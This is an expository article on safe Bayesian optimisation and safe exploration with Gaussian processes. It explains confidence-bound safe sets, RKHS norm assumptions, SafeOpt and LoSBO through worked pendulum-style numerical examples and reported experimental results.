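# Information gain as a guide to safe exploration and safe Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes

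## The problem, the Gaussian process model and the measure of information

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a machine or process by trial when some settings would cause damage and nobody knows beforehand which ones. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the trials so far to predict how each untried setting would behave, and the next trial comes from the settings that look safe under the model. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, list quadrotors, rotational drives and legged robots among the systems that engineers have tuned this way.

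*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated pendulum as a test case. The pendulum starts close to upright, and a controller has to keep it there by outputting the signal u = aθ + bθ̇ at each moment, where θ is the pendulum's angle and θ̇ its angular velocity. The engineer has to choose the gains a and b. Some pairs steady the pendulum and others make it swing hard, but its angular velocity must never exceed 0.5 radians per second during a trial. We write x for the pair (a, b) and define s(x) as 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity in the trial. A pair that peaks at 0.4 has s(x) = 0.1 and is safe, while one that peaks at 0.7 has s(x) = −0.2 and is unsafe. Any limit can be written as "s(x) is at least 0" in the same way.

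### The task

There are two unknown functions of the parameter x. The objective f measures how well a setting performs, and the constraint s measures its margin of safety. The task is to

maximise f(x) subject to s(x) ≥ 0,

with the further demand that s(x_n) ≥ 0 for every trial x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, the bad guesses included. Each trial returns two noisy readings, f(x_n) plus an error and s(x_n) plus an error. To begin at all, the engineer needs a safe seed x_0, one setting whose safety is certain before the first trial.

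In the pendulum test, Bottero and colleagues had no objective and only mapped out the safe gains. They ran the full task on a simulated Furuta pendulum, in which a horizontally rotating arm carries the pendulum. The objective f is minus the sum of the absolute angular velocities and absolute control actions over the whole trial, so the best controller holds the pendulum up with the least movement and effort. The constraint s is a fixed offset minus the summed deviation from upright. They fixed two gains and searched over the other two.

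The maximum written above may be unreachable. Suppose the safe settings form two regions separated by unsafe ground, with the seed in one and the better optimum in the other. If readings in the first region reveal nothing about the second, no sequence of safe trials will lead to the better optimum. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which treats several constraints at once (for example, on the share of users above a given signal quality), therefore seeks the best setting reachable from the initial safe set, as Bottero and colleagues do. Because s is unknown and the readings are noisy, the guarantees in this field hold only with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the engineer chooses.

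### Gaussian process regression

A trial at one setting is useful only if it also gives information about other settings, which requires an assumption about how the unknown function varies. One such assumption is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the function values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A prior mean and a kernel determine this distribution. Bottero and colleagues set the prior mean to zero. The kernel k(x, z) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and z. A common choice is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which in one dimension, with variance 1 and length-scale 1, is k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²/2). Under this kernel, the covariance between function values is near 1 for neighbouring points and near 0 for distant ones, which expresses the belief that similar settings behave similarly.

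After n readings y = (y_1, …, y_n) at x_1, …, x_n, with normally distributed noise of variance σ_ν², the updated distribution is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and variance at any point x are

μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + σ_ν² I)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + σ_ν² I)⁻¹ k_n(x)

Here k_n(x) is the list of covariances between x and the n tried points, K_n is the table of covariances among those points, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. Because of the matrix inverse, two trials at almost the same place don't count as two independent pieces of evidence. The noise term keeps the mean from passing exactly through every reading.

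With a single reading the matrices shrink to plain numbers. Let the reading be y = 2 at x = 0, with the RBF kernel above and noise variance 0.01. Writing k for exp(−x²/2),

μ_1(x) = 2k/1.01 and σ_1²(x) = 1 − k²/1.01.

| x | k | mean μ_1(x) | standard deviation σ_1(x) | probability that the value is below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.98 | 0.10 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.0001 |
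| 1 | 0.607 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.491 |

At the tried point, the prediction is nearly certain. Three length-scales away, the reading has almost no effect, so the prediction is close to the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the function's value is about equally likely to be above or below zero.

The reading y = 2 appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. A reading of −2 would have given the same standard deviations, because for a fixed kernel σ_n depends only on where the trials took place. A rule that picks trials by σ_n alone therefore takes no account of the values observed. The predictions also depend strongly on the kernel. With the same data but a length-scale of 0.5 instead of 1, the covariance between 0 and 1 falls from 0.607 to 0.135, and the predicted mean at x =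 1 drops from 1.20 to 0.27.

The correlation between two points is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the correlation between x and z is ρ and the true value at x is one standard deviation above its prediction, the prediction at z should rise by ρ times the standard deviation at z. A noise-free reading at x removes a fraction ρ² of the variance at z. Before any trial, the correlation between 0 and 1 is 0.607, so a noise-free reading at 0 would remove 36.8% of the variance at 1, and the slightly noisy reading in the example removes 36.4%.

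Observations change the correlations between function values. The prior correlation between the values at x = −1 and x = 1 is 0.135, but after the reading at 0 it is −0.36. Once the reading has nearly fixed the value at 0, a smooth function that rises to the right of 0 has probably risen from the left as well, so a high value on one side suggests a low one on the other. The information-based rules use this updated correlation, written ρ_n(x, z).

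For the full task, the model has to cover both f and s. Bottero and colleagues combine them into one function h with an extra binary input, where h(x, 0) = f(x) and h(x, 1) = s(x), and place a single GP on h. This allows a kernel under which observations of performance also affect predictions of safety. Setting the extra input to 0 or 1 gives separate means and standard deviations for f and s.

### The optimisation loop

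Bayesian optimisation without safety constraints repeats one cycle:

1. Fit the GP to all readings so far.
2. Find the x that maximises an acquisition function α(x), a score computed from the GP.
3. Run the trial at that x.
4. Add the reading to the data and start again, until the budget of trials runs out.

The third step takes the most time. A trial may take an hour on a test bench, whereas α(x) requires only computation, so the computer can evaluate it at thousands of points before choosing where to run the one real trial. The acquisition function has to balance exploration, meaning trials where the model is uncertain, against exploitation, meaning trials where it predicts good results. One of the simplest is the upper confidence bound, μ_n(x) + βσ_n(x). If the function in the table were an objective to maximise, with β = 2, the score would be 2.18 at the tried point, 2.80 at x = 1 and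 2.02 at x = 3. The highest score, 2.82, occurs about 0.83 from the first trial on either side, where the good first reading still raises the prediction and the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be higher than that reading.

Stenger and colleagues recommend starting this ordinary loop with a few scattered trials, about four more than the number of parameters. A safe version cannot do that, because any of those trials might break the machine, so it starts from the seed and works outwards.

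Experimenters usually judge a safe optimiser by its simple regret, the gap between the value of the best reachable safe setting and that of the best safe setting tried so far. If the reachable optimum is worth 3.0 and the first three safe trials are worth 1.2, 2.5 and 2.1, the simple regret after each is 1.8, 0.5 and 0.5. A trial worse than an earlier one, like the third here, leaves the simple regret unchanged and wastes only the time it took. Computing simple regret requires the true optimum, so experimenters can use it only on test problems where they already know that optimum.

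### Entropy, mutual information and information capacity

An acquisition function can also measure how much a trial is expected to reduce ignorance about some chosen question. For safety the natural question has a yes/no answer: is s(z) at least 0? If the probability of "no" is p, the entropy of the answer is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 = 0.693 nats, when p is one half. If the table above is taken as a model of s, the entropy is 0.001 nats at x = 0.5, 0.243 at x = 1, 0.670 at x = 2 and 0.693 at x = 3. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the standard deviation grows by about a quarter, while the entropy of the safety question nearly triples. The two measures can even rank two settings in opposite orders, because there is almost no doubt about the safety of a setting with a very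 high mean, even if its standard deviation is large.

The mutual information between an observation and an unknown answer is the entropy of the answer now, minus the entropy that will remain on average once the observation is in:

I(observation; answer) = H(answer) − E[H(answer given the observation)].

The E denotes the average over all possible observations, weighted by probability. Suppose a setting is safe with probability one half, so the initial entropy is 0.693 nats, and a test gives the right verdict nine times in ten. Whatever the verdict, the remaining entropy is 0.325 nats, so the test provides 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information. An observation unrelated to whether the setting is safe provides none. A single surprising reading, such as a low value next to a setting that looked safe, can increase the entropy, but the average entropy after a reading is never higher than the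 initial entropy.

The same definition applies to quantities with a continuous range. For a GP with normally distributed noise, the mutual information between a reading at x and the true function value at x is

½ ln(1 + σ_n²(x)/σ_ν²).

In the example, the first reading gave ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats about the function's value at 0. Repeating the trial there would add only 0.34 nats, while a trial at x = 2 would give 2.30 nats about the value at that point. The formula also shows that, when the noise is the same everywhere, picking the point with the largest σ_n maximises the information gained about the function's value at the tried point. This choice does not necessarily maximise information about whether a different setting is safe.

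Adding up these contributions gives the information that a set of n readings carries about the function. The information capacity γ_n is the largest total that any n points can achieve under the kernel. In the example, γ_1 is 2.31 nats. Two trials far apart carry almost 4.62 nats together, and two at the same spot carry only 2.65. As trials fill a bounded domain, they get closer together, so later ones add less new information. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, cite a 2010 proof by Srinivas and colleagues that γ_n grows more slowly than n for commonly used kernels. Their convergence bound depends on this slow growth, which they call a prerequisite for learning efficiently with GPs.

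### Constrained optimisation, safe optimisation and safe learning

In this literature, "constrained" and "safe" Bayesian optimisation are different problems. In the constrained problem, a trial may break the constraint, and only the setting chosen at the end has to satisfy it. Stenger and colleagues give the example of tuning a controller to save energy. Without a limit on tracking error, the best solution would be to set every gain to zero, so the limit is essential, but a trial that exceeds it does no harm.

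A popular score for such problems multiplies the improvement that the model expects at x by the probability that x satisfies the constraint. Under the model in the table, the point x = 2 would keep 61% of its expected improvement and could well be chosen. A safe method would reject it because of the 39% chance of damage, however large the expected improvement. Results are scored differently for the same reason. Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimisation*, measure success by opportunity cost, the gap between the true optimum and the value of the final recommendation. If the recommendation turns out to be infeasible, a penalty value replaces its own value. Infeasible trials before then use up budget but carry no other penalty.

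Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish feasibility constraints from safety constraints by the consequences of violating them. Violating a feasibility constraint produces a useless design, while violating a safety constraint breaks equipment or kills someone. They also give each problem a budget of failures, after which the search ends. The budget may be fairly large where a failure is only a crashed simulation. From here on, safe Bayesian optimisation means the case where the budget is zero.

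Even then, authors differ on which quantity must stay within the limit. Stenger and colleagues apply the limit to the noisy value measured in each trial, and Bottero and colleagues apply it to the underlying s(x). The second condition is weaker, because a setting with a true margin just above zero can still produce a reading below zero.

Safe learning, also called safe exploration, still forbids unsafe trials but has no objective to optimise. The 2022 paper by Bottero and colleagues addresses this task, which is to identify every safe setting that can be reached from x_0. The resulting map of the safe region is useful in itself, and an optimiser can use it later. However, mapping the whole region can waste trials if the best setting is close to x_0.

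At each step, methods for safe optimisation and safe learning determine the safe set S_n, the points that the next trial may use, and then maximise an acquisition function inside it. They commonly determine this set with a confidence test on the constraint, which admits x when μ_n(x) − β_nσ_n(x) is at least 0. From the safe set, SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, selects the most uncertain of the promising points, whereas Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE) selects the point where a measurement would give the most information about whether some other point is safe.

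## How the posterior decides which points may be tried

An acquisition function only ranks points that have already passed the confidence test, which requires the constraint's lower confidence bound μ_n(x) − β_nσ_n(x) to be at least 0. The confidence multiplier β_n is the number of standard deviations that the test subtracts. The safe set S_n contains the points that pass, plus the seed x_0. In their 2024 paper, Bottero and colleagues also keep every point that passed at an earlier step:

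S_n = {x : μ_n(x) − β_nσ_n(x) ≥ 0} ∪ S_{n−1}, with S_0 = {x_0}.

In the one-observation example, treat the reading of 2 at x = 0 as a reading of the constraint. With β = 2, every x between −0.82 and 0.82 passes. With β = 3, the range shrinks to between −0.60 and 0.60. Suppose β is 2 and the next trial is at x = 0.8, where the model predicts 1.44. A reading of 1.4 moves the right-hand edge of the safe set from 0.82 to 1.32. A reading of 0.1 is still positive, but it lowers the prediction at x = 0.8 to 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lower bound there becomes −0.07, so x = 0.8 no longer passes.

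Under the formula above, x = 0.8 still stays in the safe set. This is sound if every confidence interval at every step contains the true value, because passing the safety test once then proves that the point is safe. If β is only a rule of thumb, the earlier pass may have been a mistake, and the point can still be tried even after later data count against it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) instead recomputes the whole set after each trial.

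### The multiplier and the RKHS norm

Readings alone cannot determine how large β_n has to be, because a function could dip below zero between two tried points unless something restricts how abruptly it changes. The usual restriction is a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums. If s(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), the squared norm is the sum of α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs i and j.

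Functions that change quickly relative to the kernel's length-scale have large norms. With the example's kernel, a function that equals 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1 has a norm of at least 2.5. This minimum rises to 4.3 if the function reaches 0 at x = 0.5, and to 8.1 if it reaches 0 at x = 0.25. An engineer who assumes a norm of at most 4 therefore assumes that the constraint cannot fall from 2 to 0 within half a unit.

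Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 how large a multiplier is sufficient under such a bound B. Bottero and colleagues use their result in the form

β_n = B + R√(2(ln(e/δ) + γ_n)).

R limits the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian. This roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. δ is the failure probability the engineer accepts, and e is about 2.718. γ_n is the information capacity, the most that n readings can reveal about the function. It enters the formula because errors can distort the prediction in more independent ways when the readings carry more information.

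If B is a valid bound, then with probability at least 1 − δ the interval μ_n(x) ± β_nσ_n(x) contains the true value at every point x and after every reading. The probability that every trial in the run is safe is therefore also at least 1 − δ. In Bottero and colleagues' model, B must bound the norm of the combined function h, which covers both the objective and the constraint.

The proof also restricts the noise variance used in the GP formulas. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call this variance λ and require it to be greater than 1, or at least 1 if the kernel is positive definite, as the RBF kernel is. The example uses 0.01, so the formula doesn't apply to it as it stands. Setting λ to 1, with B = 3, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, gives β_1 = 3.35. But the larger λ also lowers the prediction at x = 0 from 1.98 to 1 and raises its standard deviation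 from 0.10 to 0.71. Even the seed, which has just returned a reading of 2, now fails the safety test, and it would need four such readings to pass.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore recommend a multiplier that the computer can evaluate from the data, which they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. For λ below 1 it is

β_n = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K_n/λ) − 2 ln δ),

where det is the determinant and K_n is the table of covariances among the tried points. With λ back at 0.01, the example has β_1 = 6.72 for B = 3, and the safe set reaches only to 0.27 on either side of the seed. For B = 10, it reaches to 0.10.

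### One trial or the whole run

Experimenters usually choose a much smaller multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 when they tuned a quadrotor, and Fiedler and colleagues list other studies that used constants of 2, 3 or 4. A constant multiplier gives a probability of safety for one trial at a time, and only if the GP describes the constraint correctly. Where μ_n − 2σ_n is exactly 0, the probability under the model that s is negative is 2.3%. Twenty trials at such borderline points, with independent errors, would include at least one unsafe trial with probability 37%. With β = 3, the corresponding probabilities are 0.13% and 2.7%. The chance of an unsafe trial over a real run of the same length is usually lower, because errors at nearby points are correlated and many trials lie well inside the safe set.

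The per-trial figure also depends on treating the constraint as a random draw from the GP. In the joint guarantee, the constraint is fixed and only the noise is random, so the guarantee applies to every constraint function whose norm is at most B.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* also sets β to 2, but it writes the interval as μ ± √β σ. If the software follows that formula, σ is multiplied by 1.41 rather than 2, and a borderline trial has a 7.9% chance of being unsafe under the model.

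### Certification through a Lipschitz constant

The original SafeOpt algorithm certifies a new point from its neighbours. It needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how much s can change per unit of distance. A point x′ joins the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies

μ_n(x) − β_nσ_n(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where d is the distance. In the example with β = 2, the lower bound at the seed is 1.78. If L is 2, the seed certifies everything within 0.89, slightly more than the GP test does. If L is 4, it certifies only points within 0.45. SafeOpt uses the same constant to decide which safe points count as expanders.

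Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L because in practice it is one more parameter to tune, and they certify points with the GP interval alone. Fiedler and colleagues object that a known limit on the slope is extra knowledge the algorithm should use. But SafeOpt needs B to be right as well as L, because the lower bound at the neighbour comes from the GP.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate guess for L because a bound B on the norm of s already limits how much s can change between two points: |s(x) − s(x′)| is at most B times √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)). An error in B then affects both the confidence interval and the distance rule.

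### Unsafe trials under wrong settings

When β is set by a rule of thumb, the theoretical guarantee no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the GP's mean. On average, part of the function lay outside this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

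A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Each function served as both objective and constraint, and a trial was unsafe if its value fell below a threshold. The table gives the results for β = 2, for the computed multiplier with different values of B and δ = 0.01, and for LoSBO, their alternative. Final performance is the function's value at the recommended setting, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the true maximum (100%).

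| Method | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

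With B at a quarter of its true value, the average rate of unsafe runs is still below the 1% limit set by δ. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer tunes one machine, which may resemble the worst function in the list. Setting B very high for safety also causes problems, because at twice the true norm about two thirds of the runs never got started.

There is also no recognised way to find the right value. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical bound on it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the conclusion that nobody can at present ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice, as long as safety depends on such a bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues reported no failures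 on their quadrotor with β = 2. This shows that the rule of thumb can work, but experiments on one vehicle can't distinguish a failure rate of 0% from one of 4%.

The kernel can also be wrong. Suppose the true length-scale in the example is 0.5, while the engineer assumes 1. With β = 2, the correct model would certify points up to 0.41, but the engineer's model certifies them up to 0.82. At 0.82, the risk of an unsafe trial is 2.3% under the engineer's model and 30% under the correct one. The appendix to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, which tests a length-scale of 4 instead of 1, also warns that a longer length-scale widens the safe region and raises the risk of unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues found unsafe runs when they made the length-scale four times too long, although their two figures conflict. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000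 (9.43%) for the worst function, and an average can't exceed the worst case.

Changing the acquisition function cannot correct a wrong safe set. In the example, any rule that chooses from the engineer's set may pick a point between 0.41 and 0.82, and an information-based rule computes its scores from the same mistaken posterior. One rule may happen to choose points in this dangerous strip less often than another, and so produce fewer violations in an experiment, but it cannot identify the strip. If the safe set contains only safe points, any rule confined to it is safe, even a poor one.

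### LoSBO and its assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues use this separation in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which keeps the GP for choosing trials but takes it out of the safety test. After a reading y_n at x_n, the new safe set is

S_n = S_{n−1} ∪ {x : y_n − E − L·d(x_n, x) ≥ 0},

where E is a hard limit on the size of the measurement error. The proof takes two steps. The true value at x_n is at least y_n − E, and moving a distance d away can lower it by at most L·d. With the reading of 2, an error limit of 0.3 and L = 3, everything within 0.57 of the seed is safe.

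If L and E are valid, this holds with certainty, whatever the kernel or β. The engineer may even adjust β during a run to speed up the search. The paper's tests used an E of twice the true limit, so that a setting with a small positive margin would not produce a reading below the threshold and set off a false alarm.

LoSBO's advantage in the table depends on information that a real engineer may lack. L was set by calculating each function's slope on a fine grid and adding 10%, which is possible only with a known test function. Estimating L during the run doesn't help, because the trials used for the estimate would have to be safe already. Normally distributed noise has no hard limit, so E must come from knowledge of the sensor. SafeOpt's proof that it explores properly does not carry over to LoSBO. The paper suggests that LoSBO could get stuck on some functions, although it reports no such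 case. Even so, an engineer can often judge how fast a machine responds to a change of setting, but has no comparable way to judge an RKHS norm.

### Estimating the norm, learning the kernel and adjusting β

Other researchers keep the GP test and try to estimate the unknown quantities it needs from data. Tokmak and colleagues re-estimate the norm at every step. They generate random functions in the RKHS that match the readings so far to within the noise, sort them by norm, and use one of the largest norms as B. A neural network also estimates the norm, but its estimate can only make the bound more conservative, and the proof does not rely on it.

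The theorem requires 64 random functions for 99% confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 90%. The safety guarantee then multiplies that 90% by 1 − δ. But the theorem assumes that the norm of the true function and those of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, so the user must still guess a suitable population of functions instead of guessing B directly. A constraint much rougher than the random functions would violate this assumption, and the violation might not show in the readings.

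*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) addresses the problem that finite data generally give only a lower bound on the norm. Noise-free readings of 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.5, for example, would imply a norm of at least 4.3, but a sharp dip elsewhere could make it far larger. The method evaluates the function on ever denser sets of points, computes the norm of the smoothest function through each set, and extrapolates the sequence. The evaluations must be noise-free and safe throughout, and the function must be smoother than RKHS membership alone implies. The method also does not cover the Gaussian (RBF) kernel used in the example. These conditions suit a controller that engineers can evaluate on a computer beforehand, but not a machine with unknown dangerous settings.

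For unknown kernel parameters, *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) proposes starting with a pool of candidate GPs and eliminating those that the data contradict. In one test, the pool contained the GP that had generated the function and two others with length-scales 10 and 40 times too long in one of the inputs. The algorithm discarded both wrong candidates in every repetition and eventually performed as well as if it had known the right one. It needs the right GP to be in the pool. The paper optimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, without a safety constraint, so a trial that exposes a bad candidate does no damage, whereas in safe optimisation it could break the machine.

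A different approach adjusts β after each trial according to whether it was safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on a 2024 method of this kind by Zhang, Park and Simeone. That method uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows intervals in response to their past errors. The algorithm keeps a running total that rises after an unsafe trial and falls a little after a safe one. It then sets β so that a standard normal variable lies within ±β with probability equal to the total. A total of 0.95 gives β = 1.96, and β grows without limit as the total approaches 1.

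This method needs neither a norm bound nor a correct kernel, but the engineer must be able to tell after each trial whether it was safe, and the machine must survive the unsafe ones. The guarantee limits the share of unsafe trials over the whole run, so a 5% limit permits five unsafe trials in a hundred. That suits film recommendations, one of Avery and colleagues' test cases, better than a quadrotor. They warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications, such as medicine.

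### Where the seed and the constraint data come from

Every version of the test starts from a setting that the engineer already trusts. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues started with an existing controller that was stable but performed poorly. Stenger and colleagues note that engineers can also use a model of the system to pick the starting parameters.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* starts the search from more than one point by reusing data from earlier tuning tasks. To tune the tilt of a new antenna, it finds the antenna whose response to another parameter, beamwidth, correlates best with the new antenna's. It copies ten of that antenna's tilt data points into the new antenna's GP and gives them less weight than real measurements. In one simulated run on beamwidth, the borrowed points produced three separate safe regions at the start, so the search could enter regions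 it might never have reached from a single seed.

With well-correlated antennas, the method found the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt for several constraints. But points certified as safe using another antenna's data are safe only if the two antennas behave alike, and similarity in beamwidth has to imply similarity in tilt. The comparison measures the best value found after each trial, not whether borrowed data led to unsafe trials.

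In other problems, even a completed trial doesn't reveal the value of the constraint. Avery and colleagues consider a new drug that must not do worse than the standard treatment by more than a tolerance ω. The constraint is the patient's outcome minus the outcome the same patient would have had under the standard treatment, plus ω. The second outcome can't be observed, so they replace it with an upper limit estimated from earlier patients, set so that the true value exceeds it with probability at most ε. This probability bound requires the earlier patients to be comparable with the new ones, or weights that correctly adjust for the differences.

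The estimate uses up part of the permitted violation rate. If the target is 5% and ε is 1%, the optimiser has to aim for about 4%. With four estimated quantities at 1% each, it has to aim for about 1%, which makes the search more cautious.

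## Choosing the most uncertain safe point

Once the confidence test has determined the safe set, the simplest rule for choosing the next trial is uncertainty sampling, which picks the safe point with the largest posterior standard deviation σ_n(x). The rule comes from active learning, where the goal is to model the whole function accurately rather than find its optimum. Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined it with a safety test. They used a GP classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones and an entropy criterion to pick the trials. They tested the method on a controller that has to hold up an inverted pendulum.

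Later work on safe active learning keeps this form. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) maximises σ(x) subject to a limit α on the probability that x is unsafe. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) requires a 0.977 probability of safety, which amounts to the confidence test with β = 2. The paper warns that this probability describes a point drawn at random, whereas an acquisition function does not choose points at random. For example, in the one-observation case σ_1 grows with distance from the seed, so uncertainty sampling selects the edge of the safe set at 0.82, where the risk under the model reaches the 2.3% limit.

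The rule also extends to machines with several outputs, for which *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2022) replaces the variance with the determinant of the outputs' covariance matrix. In dynamic systems, a trial is usually a whole trajectory, such as a steady ramp from one operating point to another, and *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) chooses among trajectories instead of points.

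### Uncertainty sampling as an information rule

The entropy of a normal distribution with variance v is ½ ln(2πe·v). Before the trial, the reading at x has variance σ_n²(x) + σ_ν², because both the function value and the noise are uncertain. For someone who already knew the function, only the noise variance σ_ν² would remain. The difference between the two entropies gives the formula already used for the information in a reading:

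½ ln(2πe(σ_n²(x) + σ_ν²)) − ½ ln(2πe·σ_ν²) = ½ ln(1 + σ_n²(x)/σ_ν²).

This is the information a reading at x gives about the whole function, not only about its value at x, because the values elsewhere affect the reading only through the value at x. If the noise is the same everywhere, a reading at the most uncertain safe point therefore gives more information about the whole function than a reading at any other safe point. In the example, a reading gives 1.41 nats at x = 0.4 and 1.96 nats at the edge of the safe set.

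When the kernel is fixed, σ_n does not depend on the readings, so an engineer without a safety constraint could plan the entire sequence of trials before running any of them. With a safety constraint, the readings matter because they determine which points pass the safety test. They also matter if the software refits the kernel's parameters during the run, which *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* recommends from experience.

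When the noise varies, the most uncertain point may not be the most informative. Suppose the noise variance in the example is 0.01 between −0.5 and 0.5 but 1 outside that range, perhaps because the machine vibrates there. Uncertainty sampling still picks 0.82, where a reading now gives only 0.20 nats of information. A reading at 0.5 gives 1.59 nats, even though the standard deviation there is smaller. It would take seven readings at 0.82 to halve the standard deviation there, while at the lower noise level one would be more than enough.

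Even with constant noise, learning about the whole function may be the wrong goal. Suppose the parameter in the example cannot go below −0.8, and the second trial, at x = 0.8, gave the reading of 1.4. The safe set then runs from −0.8 to 1.32. It already reaches the lower limit, so it can only expand to the right. The table compares a trial at each end of the safe set, using x = 1.5 as an example of a point not yet certified.

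| | Trial at −0.8 | Trial at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before the trial | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Information about the whole function | 1.80 nats | 1.36 nats |
| Share of the variance at x = 1.5 that the reading removes | 12% | 91% |

Uncertainty sampling picks −0.8, which is the right choice for modelling the function accurately but a poor one for finding out whether 1.5 is safe.

The mismatch can be worse when the function to learn and the constraint are different functions, because measuring one where it is most uncertain may give little information about the other. *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* (2021) therefore adds a separate score for expanding the safe region. This score favours uncertain points close to the estimated boundary, or the most uncertain point if none are close. The method has to balance this score against the one for learning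 the target function, since the two can favour different trials.

According to Bottero and colleagues, most safe exploration methods keep uncertainty sampling but confine it to a subset of the safe set. SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE differ in their choice of subset.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed SafeOpt for problems where one function is both objective and constraint. One of their test cases is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where the muscle response should be as strong as possible and must never fall below a threshold. In the notation used here, f and s then differ only by a constant. The algorithm works on a finite list of points and repeats these steps:

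1. Compute the confidence interval μ_n(x) ± β_nσ_n(x) at every point and intersect it with all earlier intervals for that point, so that intervals can shrink but never grow. Call the ends l_n(x) and u_n(x), and the width w_n(x).
2. Update the safe set, using the lower ends and the Lipschitz constant L.
3. Find the potential maximisers, the safe points whose upper end u_n(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set. Any other safe point is certainly worse than some point already in the set, provided the intervals are right.
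4. Find the expanders, the safe points x for which some uncertified point x′ satisfies u_n(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. If the constraint at x turned out as high as its interval allows, x would certify x′.
5. Run the trial at the point with the widest interval among the potential maximisers and expanders.

The engineer can stop when the widest of these intervals is narrower than a chosen tolerance ε. SafeOpt then recommends the safe point whose interval has the highest lower end.

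In the example with two readings, if f = s, the lower end of the seed's interval is 1.78, and the interval at x = 1.3 runs from 0.05 to 1.56. The point 1.3 therefore can't be the maximum, but it may still be an expander. Without the expanders, the search would never try it and could not reach any good points beyond 1.32. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues saw this happen with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that picks the safe point with the highest upper confidence bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 different seeds for each, Safe-UCB did worse than SafeOpt on average. In some runs it never tried the low-valued points near the boundary and got stuck at a local optimum.

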